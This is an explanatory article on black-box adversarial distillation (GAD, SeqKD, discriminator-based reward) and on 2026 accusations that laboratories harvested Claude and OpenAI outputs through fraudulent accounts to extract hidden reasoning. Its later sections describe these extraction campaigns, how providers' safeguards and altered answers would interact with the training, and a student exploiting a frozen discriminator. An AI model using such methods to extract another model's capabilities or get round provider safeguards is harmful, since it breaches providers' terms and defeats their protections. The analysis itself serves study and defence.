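# Adversarial distillation: training a language model to be indistinguishable from a stronger model whose text is all one can see

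## Learning from a stronger model when only its text is visible

Adversarial distillation trains a language model, the *student*, to imitate a stronger one, the *teacher*. Both answer the same prompts, and a third model, the *discriminator*, learns to tell their answers apart. It gives each answer a score, which is higher the more the answer resembles the teacher's, and the student learns to write answers that score higher. The discriminator keeps training as the student improves, so it has to detect increasingly subtle differences. The method needs only the teacher's written answers, so the teacher can be a commercial model behind an API, the interface through which a customer's program sends a prompt and gets text back.

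Distillation itself is an older technique. Large models are slow and expensive to run, and a small model that learns from a large one often does better than one that learns from ordinary data alone. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compressed a translation system this way. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. It also beat a baseline without distillation by 4.2 points of BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) when both models took the most likely word at each step. Kim and Rush had built their own teacher and could look at anything inside it, which someone who wants to distil a commercial chatbot can't do.

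### What an API shows and what it holds back

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and appends it to the text. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might assign 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney", and the rest to other tokens. If it draws "Canberra", the user sees that word but not the probabilities.

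The hidden probabilities would help a student because a full distribution shows how the alternatives relate to one another and, Kim and Rush add, makes the training signal less noisy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, illustrate the difference with a car at a crossroads. An expert who turns right supplies a "hard label", which records only the choice. A teacher network that puts 80% on right and 20% on left supplies a "soft label". They reserve the word distillation for learning from soft labels and call learning from hard labels imitation learning. By that usage, distilling a commercial chatbot from its text alone is imitation learning.

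Language-model researchers draw this distinction differently. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft Research paper that introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), calls distillation *white-box* when the student can use the teacher's probabilities or internal states, and *black-box* when it has only the teacher's text.

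Providers seldom explain why they withhold the probabilities, though some APIs do return them for a few of the most likely tokens, a small part of the whole distribution. The reason is probably commercial, since whatever helps a student learn also helps a competitor's student learn. OpenAI publicly makes this argument about the intermediate steps that a model generates before its final answer, which it also hides. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes these traces as especially valuable training data because they can contain information that the answer leaves out.

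Even when both models are public, they may split the same text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up position by position. Chi and colleagues treated one such pairing as a black-box problem, with the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as teacher and Llama models as students.

### Copying the teacher's answers

The usual response to a black box is to collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student on them, as if they were the model answers in a textbook. This is *sequence-level knowledge distillation*, or SeqKD. Kim and Rush coined the term for something slightly more ambitious. Earlier methods matched the student to the teacher one word at a time, and they wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. If $p_T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to a complete answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $p_S(y \mid x)$ is the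 student's, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SeqKD}} = -\sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\,\log p_S(y \mid x).$$

The sum runs over every possible sentence, so nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term, the highest-scoring sentence from a beam search (a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences in parallel). They trained the teacher, ran beam search with it over the training set, and trained the student on the results. They conceded that one sentence seems a poor substitute for the whole distribution, since it held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German–English measurements. The method still worked, and on English-to-German translation it did better than word-by-word matching.

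A footnote in their paper mentions the variant that suits an API. The sum above is an average over the teacher's answers, so one can estimate it by sampling answers from the teacher and averaging $-\log p_S$ over them. This calculation doesn't require knowing the teacher's probabilities, because they already determined which answers the teacher wrote. SeqKD can therefore still be used when only the teacher's text is visible.

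During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens, but in use it has to predict each token from its own. After an early mistake, it is continuing a kind of text that its training never contained, which makes another mistake more likely. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. Kim and Rush gave the fact that wrong predictions can propagate forward as a reason to consider whole sentences. But the last step of their method is ordinary next-word training on new data, so the student still learns to predict only from the teacher's prefixes.

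If a learner makes errors at a small rate $\epsilon$ in situations that the expert visited, its total extra error over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) takes this standard result from work on sequential decisions that predates language-model distillation. In a simple worst case, the learner has a chance $\epsilon$ of leaving the expert's path at each step and never returns, so every remaining step is spoiled. An early slip spoils nearly $T$ steps and a late one almost none, so the expected total is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$. With one slip per 10,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, that is about 50 spoiled tokens per answer on average, compared with 0.1 if slips did no further harm.

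Real tasks vary a lot in how close they come to that ceiling. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) tested *behavioural cloning*, the counterpart of SeqKD for agents that act in an environment, on nine simulated control tasks. On a walking humanoid, it never got past 60% of the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it had. On Reacher, another task, it performed excellently and needed fewer demonstrations than the method they were proposing. These were small networks moving simulated bodies, so the figures don't carry over to chatbots, but they suggest that compounding error depends as much on the task as on the training method.

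### Letting the student write first

Suppose the prompt is "A train covers 120 km in 1.5 hours. How far does it go in 4 hours at the same speed?" The teacher's stored answer is "120 ÷ 1.5 = 80 km/h, so 320 km". When the student generates its own answer, it begins "120 ÷ 1.5 = 90 km/h".

SeqKD gives the student no training in what to do after "90", because its only example for the prompt continues from "80". In *on-policy* training, the student writes its own answer, including the wrong speed, and then gets feedback that "90" was a bad choice and that stopping to check after it would have been better than going straight on to "360 km".

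Training is *on-policy* when the current version of the student wrote the text being corrected. (The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is whatever chooses the next action, here the next token.) The teacher's answers are *off-policy*, and strictly speaking, so are answers the student wrote hundreds of updates ago, because the student has changed since. Song and Zheng distinguish both terms from *offline*, which means learning from a fixed collection, whoever wrote it.

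In the usual form of on-policy distillation the feedback consists of the teacher's probabilities. The teacher processes the student's answer token by token, and at each position its distribution gives the probability of the token that the student chose. Say the student gave "90" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The logarithm of the ratio, $\ln(0.01/0.4) \approx -3.7$, then acts as a penalty on that choice. A token to which the teacher gives more probability than the student did earns a bonus. Summed over an answer and averaged over the student's answers, with the sign reversed, these log ratios make up the *reverse KL divergence*:

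$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\big[\log p_S(y \mid x) - \log p_T(y \mid x)\big].$$

The reverse KL is large when the student often writes things that the teacher would rarely write. SeqKD instead minimises the forward KL, up to a constant that the student can't affect. An API customer can do this because it requires only the teacher's text and the student's probabilities for that text. Estimating the reverse KL requires text from the student, which takes no API calls, but also the teacher's probability for that text, which the API does not return.

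A customer could send half-finished student answers to the API and ask for continuations, using one call per prefix. The continuations would be useful as additional teacher text, but they would not score what the student wrote. Chi and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation is infeasible here under the standard likelihood-based approach.

White-box access also has limits. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student once the student's prefix has gone wrong. In the train example, a teacher that has to continue from "90 km/h" might well multiply that speed by four rather than correct it.

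### A discriminator in place of the missing probabilities

A version of this problem had already arisen in imitation learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents three foundational methods, each with a rough counterpart in distillation. Behavioural cloning trains the learner on the expert's recorded actions, as SeqKD trains the student on the teacher's text. DAgger (dataset aggregation) queries the expert for the right action in situations the learner has reached through its own actions, much as white-box on-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities on the student's text. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is for a learner that has recordings of the expert but cannot query it further.

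GAIL took its mechanism from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Their early successes were with images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. When the discriminator can no longer tell the difference, the generator has matched the data. The discriminator learns from examples what makes a picture look real, so nobody has to write a formula for it.

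Ho and Ermon applied this idea to behaviour instead of pictures. Their discriminator classifies pairs of a situation and an action, and its output becomes the penalty that a reinforcement-learning algorithm tries to reduce. The learner acts for itself throughout training, so it gets feedback in the situations its own mistakes create, without further help from the expert. On the humanoid task, where behavioural cloning had failed, their method, GAIL, matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. However, it needed about as many interactions with the environment as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward. Ho and Ermon suspected that starting from a behavioural clone would reduce this number considerably.

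In an image GAN, the discriminator's error signal can pass back through the pixels to the generator because pixel values can change by small amounts. Words are discrete and can't be adjusted this way, so the signal can't pass through them. SeqGAN (Lantao Yu and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by treating the text generator as a policy and the discriminator's score for a finished sequence as its reward. The generator can then be trained with reinforcement learning, which uses only the score and doesn't have to differentiate through the choice of a word.

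In GAD, the generator and discriminator are both large language models, and a proprietary model's answers take the place of a GAN's real data. Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher in their main experiments, and open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as the students. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student, and learns which to prefer, whereas a classic GAN discriminator learns to label each item real or fake. Before adversarial training, the student is trained with ordinary SeqKD, a head start similar to the one Ho and Ermon had recommended. Chi and colleagues report that every student trained with the GPT-5-Chat teacher scored higher with GAD than with SeqKD alone.

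The discriminator's score is coarser than the token-level feedback it replaces. In the train example, a white-box teacher penalizes the token "90", while a GAD discriminator gives the whole answer one score. The student has to learn which choices lowered the score from many answers with different scores. The discriminator has no access to the right answer as such, so whether its score reflects the arithmetic depends on what it has learned about how the two models' answers differ.

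### Three things called "adversarial distillation"

The name "adversarial distillation" can refer to the contest between student and discriminator, but Yuxin Jiang and colleagues had already used it in 2023 for Lion, which trains no discriminator. In Lion, a proprietary model compares the student's answers with the teacher's, identifies the instructions on which the student falls short, and generates new ones that are similarly hard. This search for hard instructions is the adversarial part. The student still learns by SeqKD, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to the new instructions.

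In the third meaning, used in security and policy, "adversarial" describes the person doing the distilling. The *Issue Brief* (February 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts adversarial distillation with the authorised kind and says that it often violates a developer's terms of use. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* applied the term to an operation that had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's definition covers any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another.

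The first and third meanings overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists common methods of malicious actors, including training a discriminator on teacher and student outputs and then optimising the student until the discriminator can't separate them. That description fits GAD well, though the brief lists the method under "Prompt Generation for Reinforcement Learning". The brief also lists plain fine-tuning on collected answers, and notes that every method on the list has benign uses. So a company that runs GAD on its own flagship model is doing adversarial distillation in the technical sense, but nothing the Forum objects to. Someone who breaks a provider's terms to fine-tune on its chatbot's answers is doing it in the Forum's sense, even without a discriminator.

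## Choosing a teacher and collecting its answers

Anyone who distils a model from its text alone must choose which model to imitate and which of its answers to collect. For GAD, Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers once, before training, and used only the stored text from then on. Some rival methods keep querying the teacher throughout training.

### The answers GAD learned from

Chi and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a cleaned version of a public dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, and collected one GPT-5-Chat answer for each. They capped prompts at 2,048 tokens and answers at 1,536, and reserved 500 samples from the same dataset for testing.

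On the test prompts, GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens. If the training answers were about as long, the corpus holds about 66 million tokens of teacher text, and the cap affected few answers. A tighter cap could cut many answers off mid-sentence. The discriminator could then learn to treat this as a sign of the teacher, and the student would earn reward for stopping mid-sentence too.

Training makes three passes through the corpus, one in the warm-up (the initial phase of ordinary fine-tuning) and two in the adversarial phase. On each adversarial pass, the student writes eight answers to every prompt, and the discriminator compares each one with the same stored teacher answer. The 200,000 teacher answers therefore provide about 3.2 million comparisons with no further API calls. The same corpus can also be used to train another student or try different settings, even after the provider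 has retired the teacher.

But a fixed corpus can't adapt to the student. If the student turns out to be weak at database queries halfway through training, it can train only on the database questions that the chatbot users happened to ask.

### What a single answer leaves out

Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name, and the teacher would suggest Luna 40% of the time, Milo 30%, and something else otherwise. If the corpus contains only the answer "Milo", it doesn't show how often the teacher would suggest that name. This hardly matters for a question like the capital of Australia, because the teacher would almost always give the same answer. But a single answer isn't enough to tell whether the teacher's answers to that prompt vary.

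If the teacher gives a certain kind of answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$, one sample misses it 70% of the time, four samples 24%, and eight samples about 6%.

The same gap affects questions with a right answer. If the teacher solves a problem on 70% of its attempts, there is a 30% chance that the stored answer is wrong. When it is wrong, training teaches the discriminator to score it above the student's answers, including any correct ones.

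The discriminator can make up for some of this because it learns from all the prompts together. The stored answers to other prompts about pets will contain other names, and habits of tone or layout show up thousands of times. But it can't recover how the teacher's answers to any one prompt vary. It might also memorise some of the stored answers over three passes, and then its score would measure resemblance to one sample rather than to the teacher in general.

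One could use the same 200,000 calls to collect four answers to each of 50,000 prompts. Chi and colleagues didn't report trying this. More prompts are probably better for a general chatbot, since users ask about so many things. Repeated sampling seems more attractive for a narrow task with few available prompts.

### Permission to train on the answers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have long restricted customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. The wording differs between companies and between their consumer and business products, and the companies revise it, so anyone collecting answers needs to read the terms that apply to their account at the time.

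Much depends on what counts as competing. A firm that trains a small model to sort its own support emails can argue that it doesn't compete with anyone. That argument is harder to make for a GAD student, which learns to answer any prompt the way the teacher would. Chi and colleagues don't say what permission they had to train on GPT-5-Chat's answers. They work at Microsoft, which has its own agreements with OpenAI, so their paper doesn't show what an outside laboratory may do.

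A laboratory can avoid the problem by distilling its own model, which is common practice, or by choosing a teacher with openly published weights. In both cases it can also compute the teacher's probabilities, so it has less need for a black-box method. Except when the teacher and student use different tokens, GAD is most needed with closed commercial models, whose terms restrict it.

In the one comparison available, students trained from an open teacher did about as well as students trained from GPT-5-Chat. Chi and colleagues trained two Llama students with GAD, each once from GPT-5-Chat and once from the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. GPT-4o then scored the students' answers against reference answers it had written itself, on a scale where 50 means parity. Averaged over four test sets, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 49.9 with the open teacher and 49.7 with GPT-5-Chat. The 3-billion-parameter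 student scored 47.9 with the open teacher and 48.7 with GPT-5-Chat. This is weak evidence that the choice of teacher doesn't matter, because the two teachers scored within two points of each other on every test set and the warm-up used a higher learning rate with the open teacher.

Open weights can come with conditions too. Meta's licence for Llama 3 barred users from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. The licence for Llama 3.1, released a few months later, allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

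### What the law has not settled

Terms of use are a contract that binds the people who agreed to it. A provider's claim is much less clear against someone who never opened an account and trained on answers that other people had published. Copyright may not help the provider, because US law requires a human author. Google has called the extraction of its models' abilities a form of intellectual property theft, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, but Google is an interested party and its view is not a court ruling.

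Computer Weekly also describes the awkward position of the companies making these complaints. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. In 2023, Anthropic had told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works was lawful because training analyses statistical relationships between words and concepts. A distiller could say the same about training on Claude's answers. The providers can reply that the distiller accepted their terms, whereas the book authors had no contract with the AI companies. That gives the providers an additional legal claim but does little to answer the charge of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese firms' conduct differed from their own, but had received no response when it published the article.

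### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public account of large-scale harvesting is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

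It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The DeepSeek total is smaller than the corpus that Chi and colleagues used for GAD, but it is enough to train on. The exchanges may have been very different in kind from that corpus, though, so the totals alone are weak evidence of how much each laboratory gained.

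Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions. It cites network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check the underlying records.

The US government has since made broader accusations. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that in April a White House memo alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale Chinese campaign against American models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named the three companies Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knew of it.

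In their advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But by their own account R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 wasn't released until August of that year. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 sold under the same names, but they don't distinguish between versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so a model's presence on the list doesn't by itself show that anyone broke its terms.

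The attempt to extract hidden reasoning that OpenAI reported on 30 September took place in July. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days and found related activity across more than 15,000 users. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether one actor was behind everything.

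Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI also didn't disclose how many requests succeeded or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is over what the companies did and whether they had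 the right to do it. China has also threatened unspecified "countermeasures" if Washington uses the allegations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

None of these accounts describes anyone training a discriminator. Anthropic's comes closest, saying that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. But there the teacher does the judging, so there is no discriminator to train. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that Chinese actors had moved on to pipelines that include "reinforcement-style preference optimisation", as quoted by Computer Weekly. That phrase could cover GAD, but it also covers many methods that are more common.

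Providers would have trouble telling whether their answers are being used for GAD or for plain fine-tuning. They see only the prompts they receive and the answers they return, since the training happens on someone else's computers, and both methods can use the same corpus.

### What the new defences protect

Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the number of Claude's reasoning tokens extracted in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the evidence so far is from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will work against new techniques.

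In November, OpenAI reported an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In a second test, aimed at the reasoning for the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

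These are large reductions, if they hold outside the companies' own tests. But the measures would have done little to stop anyone from collecting the corpus that GAD used, which contains only ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. Hiding the reasoning limits what a student can learn from such a corpus, but the student can still learn to imitate the answers. Account bans are a more direct obstacle. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

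The defences also affect customers who aren't distilling anything. According to Clubic, Anthropic claims that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but since 24 September the company has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones. Some developers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

### How altered answers would change the discriminator

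One recommendation from the NSA, CISA and FBI is that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for illicit training without making them worse for legitimate customers. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic gives examples, and Chi and colleagues didn't test GAD on altered answers, so what follows is inferred from how the method works.

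The discriminator cannot separate the teacher's own writing from changes the provider made to it. Suppose the altered answers all contain an unusual phrase that the student rarely writes. The discriminator will use the phrase to tell the collected answers from the student's, and the student can raise its score by adopting the phrase without improving in any other way. Once the student uses the phrase as often as the collected answers do, it no longer distinguishes them, and the discriminator has to rely on other differences. The provider would have slowed the training somewhat and left a recognisable trace in the student.

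Errors in the content could do more damage. Suppose the altered answer to the train question gives 340 km instead of 320. Plain fine-tuning teaches the student to write 340. GAD does this too during the warm-up, and its discriminator then learns to rank 340 above a correct 320 for that prompt. Rare errors with no pattern mostly add noise, because the discriminator has little to generalise from, but if the errors follow a pattern, it may learn to reward that kind of mistake on other prompts as well. It isn't obvious whether such errors would harm GAD more than plain fine-tuning.

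Summarised reasoning causes a different problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's models now summarise their reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says Gemini went from showing its reasoning to hiding it, probably because Google feared distillation. For the train question, a summary might read "found the speed, then applied it to four hours". A discriminator trained on such summaries would favour student text that mentions the steps without carrying them out. It could lower the student's score for writing "120 ÷ 1.5 = 80", even if a small model needs to write out that line to reach the right answer.

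## What the discriminator learns and why its score can serve as a reward

During GAD's adversarial phase, the student no longer trains directly on the teacher's answers. They influence it only through the discriminator's score, so what the student learns depends on what that score measures. With unlimited data and a perfect discriminator, an answer's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of writing it divided by the student's, plus a constant. A small step towards higher scores is then a step towards a lower reverse KL, which seemed to require the teacher's hidden probabilities.

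### The objective

Chi and colleagues set the two models against each other over a single quantity, which the discriminator $D$ tries to make small and the student $G$ (for "generator") tries to make large:

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_T)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_T$ is the teacher's stored answer to it, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the corpus of these pairs. The student's new answer to the same prompt is $y_S = G(x)$. $D(y)$ is the discriminator's score for an answer, given the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the student's random choices. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the score gap into the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the first answer is the teacher's.

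This way of turning scores into probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on much the same principle. If both answers get the same score, the estimate is ½ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the teacher's answer is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. The estimate and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither.

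A discriminator that gives every answer the same score has a loss of $\log 2$ whatever the student writes. The best discriminator's loss is therefore never higher than $\log 2$, and it is lower whenever one model writes some answer more often than the other does. The student can raise this loss to its maximum of $\log 2$ only by writing each answer exactly as often as the teacher does.

In practice, Chi and colleagues have the student maximise its own average score, $D(y_S)$, instead of optimising the full expression. If the student's answer scores four points below the teacher's, a small increase in its score changes the full expression by only 1.8% of that increase, so a student far behind the teacher would get almost no training signal. With the raw score as the reward, the whole increase counts. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) call this the standard non-saturating surrogate in *Persistent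 Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a Meta AI study that builds on GAD.

### The best possible score

Ma and colleagues also work out which scores minimise the discriminator's loss for a fixed prompt. They assume that the number of possible answers is finite and that both models give every answer a nonzero probability.

Take two of these answers, $i$ and $j$, and let $d = D(i) - D(j)$ be the gap between their scores. The discriminator can meet this pair in two ways. Either the teacher wrote $i$ and the student wrote $j$, which has probability $p_T(i)\,p_S(j)$, or the teacher wrote $j$ and the student wrote $i$, which has probability $p_T(j)\,p_S(i)$. The pair therefore contributes

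$$p_T(i)\,p_S(j)\,\log(1+e^{-d}) \;+\; p_T(j)\,p_S(i)\,\log(1+e^{d})$$

to the loss. The first term falls as $d$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

$$e^{d} = \frac{p_T(i)\,p_S(j)}{p_T(j)\,p_S(i)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \log\frac{p_T(i)}{p_S(i)} - \log\frac{p_T(j)}{p_S(j)}.$$

In other words, the discriminator's odds that $i$ came from the teacher should equal the actual odds.

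That settles one pair, but the scores have to suit every pair at once. If $i$ beats $j$ by one point and $j$ beats $k$ by one point, $i$ has to beat $k$ by two, and gaps worked out separately might not add up like this. Here they do, because each gap is the difference between two values of the same function. The score

$$D^{*}(y) = \log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

gives every pair its ideal gap, so it also minimises the total. The constant $c(x)$ can be any number and can differ between prompts, since the loss never compares answers to different prompts. If the discriminator also trains on answers from earlier versions of the student, as Ma and colleagues recommend, the probability under that mixture replaces $p_S$.

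They illustrate the result with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the opposite. A pair in which the teacher wrote A and the student wrote B has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A pair in which the teacher wrote B and the student wrote A has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds are 16 to 1, so A should score $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ points more than B. In the other 32% of pairs, both models gave the same kind of answer, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

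The same formula gives the ideal gap at other stages of training:

| Student's share of A | A's score minus B's score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.81 |

When the student gives answer A 80% of the time, it matches the teacher. A and B then score the same, so the student can't raise its reward by changing how often it gives each. If the student gives A 90% of the time, B scores higher, even though the teacher gives A more often, because the student gives B less often than the teacher does.

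*Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a classic GAN discriminator, which labels each sample real or fake instead of comparing answers in pairs, recovers the same log ratio in language models that generate text by removing noise. The labelling version also fixes the constant, which the pairwise version leaves free. In practice, Chi and colleagues found that the pairwise loss worked better. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, judged by GPT-4o, scored 48.9 on the chatbot conversations with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with the labelling loss. On the other three test sets, the averages were 47.9 and 46.4. Both losses lead to the same ratio in theory, so the difference presumably comes from how they behave with limited data and training, or from chance.

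### From the score to the reverse KL

The student learns from its score through a *policy gradient*. It writes answers, then adjusts its weights to make each one more or less likely in proportion to its score. The average update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\big[D(y)\,\nabla \log p_S(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla \log p_S(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the student's weights should move to make $y$ more likely. The average of this term on its own is zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and the student can't make every answer more likely at once. So a constant added to every score has no effect on the average update. Replacing $D$ with the ideal score $D^{*}$ gives

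$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\big[\big(\log p_T(y\mid x) - \log p_S(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla \log p_S(y\mid x)\big].$$

Now compare this with the reverse KL. With its sign reversed, it is the student's average of $\log p_T - \log p_S$. Changing the student's weights affects that average in two ways. It changes which answers the student writes, and this contributes exactly $g$. It also changes the $\log p_S$ inside the average, and this contributes $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_S]$, which is zero for the reason just given. Therefore

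$$g = -\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T).$$

The per-token log ratios used in white-box distillation add up over an answer to the ideal discriminator's score, apart from a constant. An ideal discriminator therefore gives the student the same average update as a teacher whose probabilities are visible.

The white-box student can still learn from fewer samples. The update formula in *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) credits each token only with the log ratios from its own position onwards, because a token can't affect what came before it. In the earlier train example, the words after "90" aren't penalized for that mistake. GAD's single score also penalizes any sensible steps that followed the mistake, which makes each update noisier.

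The equality also holds only for a discriminator that matches the current student. Suppose the student that gives A 20% of the time keeps training against the same fixed scores. A's score stays 2.77 points above B's, so the student scores best by always giving A, even though the teacher gives it only 80% of the time. A discriminator that kept training would favour B as soon as the student passed 80%. Chi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they froze a discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

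### Why the student settles on some of the teacher's answers

If the student can match the teacher exactly, it makes no difference in principle whether it minimises the forward KL, as SeqKD does, or the reverse KL, because both are zero when the models match. A small student usually can't match a large teacher, and then minimising one divergence leads to a different compromise from minimising the other.

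Chi and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy experiment. The teacher outputs a digit from 0 to 9 according to a mixture of bell curves, which has several peaks, or *modes*. The student is a single bell curve, so it can't reproduce them all, and it is trained only on samples of the teacher's output. SeqKD spreads the student's probability over all the digits, which is called *mode-covering* behaviour. GAD, using a simple policy-gradient algorithm called REINFORCE, is *mode-seeking*, meaning that it concentrates the student's probability in a region where one peak can fit the teacher well.

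A made-up example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the teacher picks 2 and 7 with probability 45% each, and each of the other eight digits with probability 1.25%. One possible student picks all ten digits equally often. Another picks 2 with probability 91% and each of the other nine digits with probability 1%.

| Student | Forward KL (SeqKD) | Reverse KL (ideal GAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1.15 | 1.36 |
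| One peak at 2 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

Lower is better, so SeqKD would choose the evenly spread student and an ideal GAD would choose the peaked one. The forward KL averages over what the teacher writes, so it penalizes the peaked student for almost never picking 7. The reverse KL averages over what the student writes, so it penalizes the evenly spread student, because 80% of that student's choices are digits the teacher hardly ever picks.

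*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes the forward KL as averaging modes and warns that this can lead to dangerous behaviour. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a learner that averages them may drive into it. A chatbot that blends two ways of solving a problem can fail similarly. But mode-seeking can reduce variety. In the earlier cat-name example, a small student might nearly always suggest Luna. This hardly matters for a maths problem, but it does if the user wants a list of ideas.

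Chi and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking makes distillation more effective for language models. The toy experiment supports this only weakly, because it involves no language model and doesn't measure answer quality. It does isolate the effect of the divergence, since each output is a single digit and an early mistake can't affect later tokens. In real training, GAD also differs from SeqKD by letting the student learn from its own answers, so either this or mode-seeking could explain its better scores.

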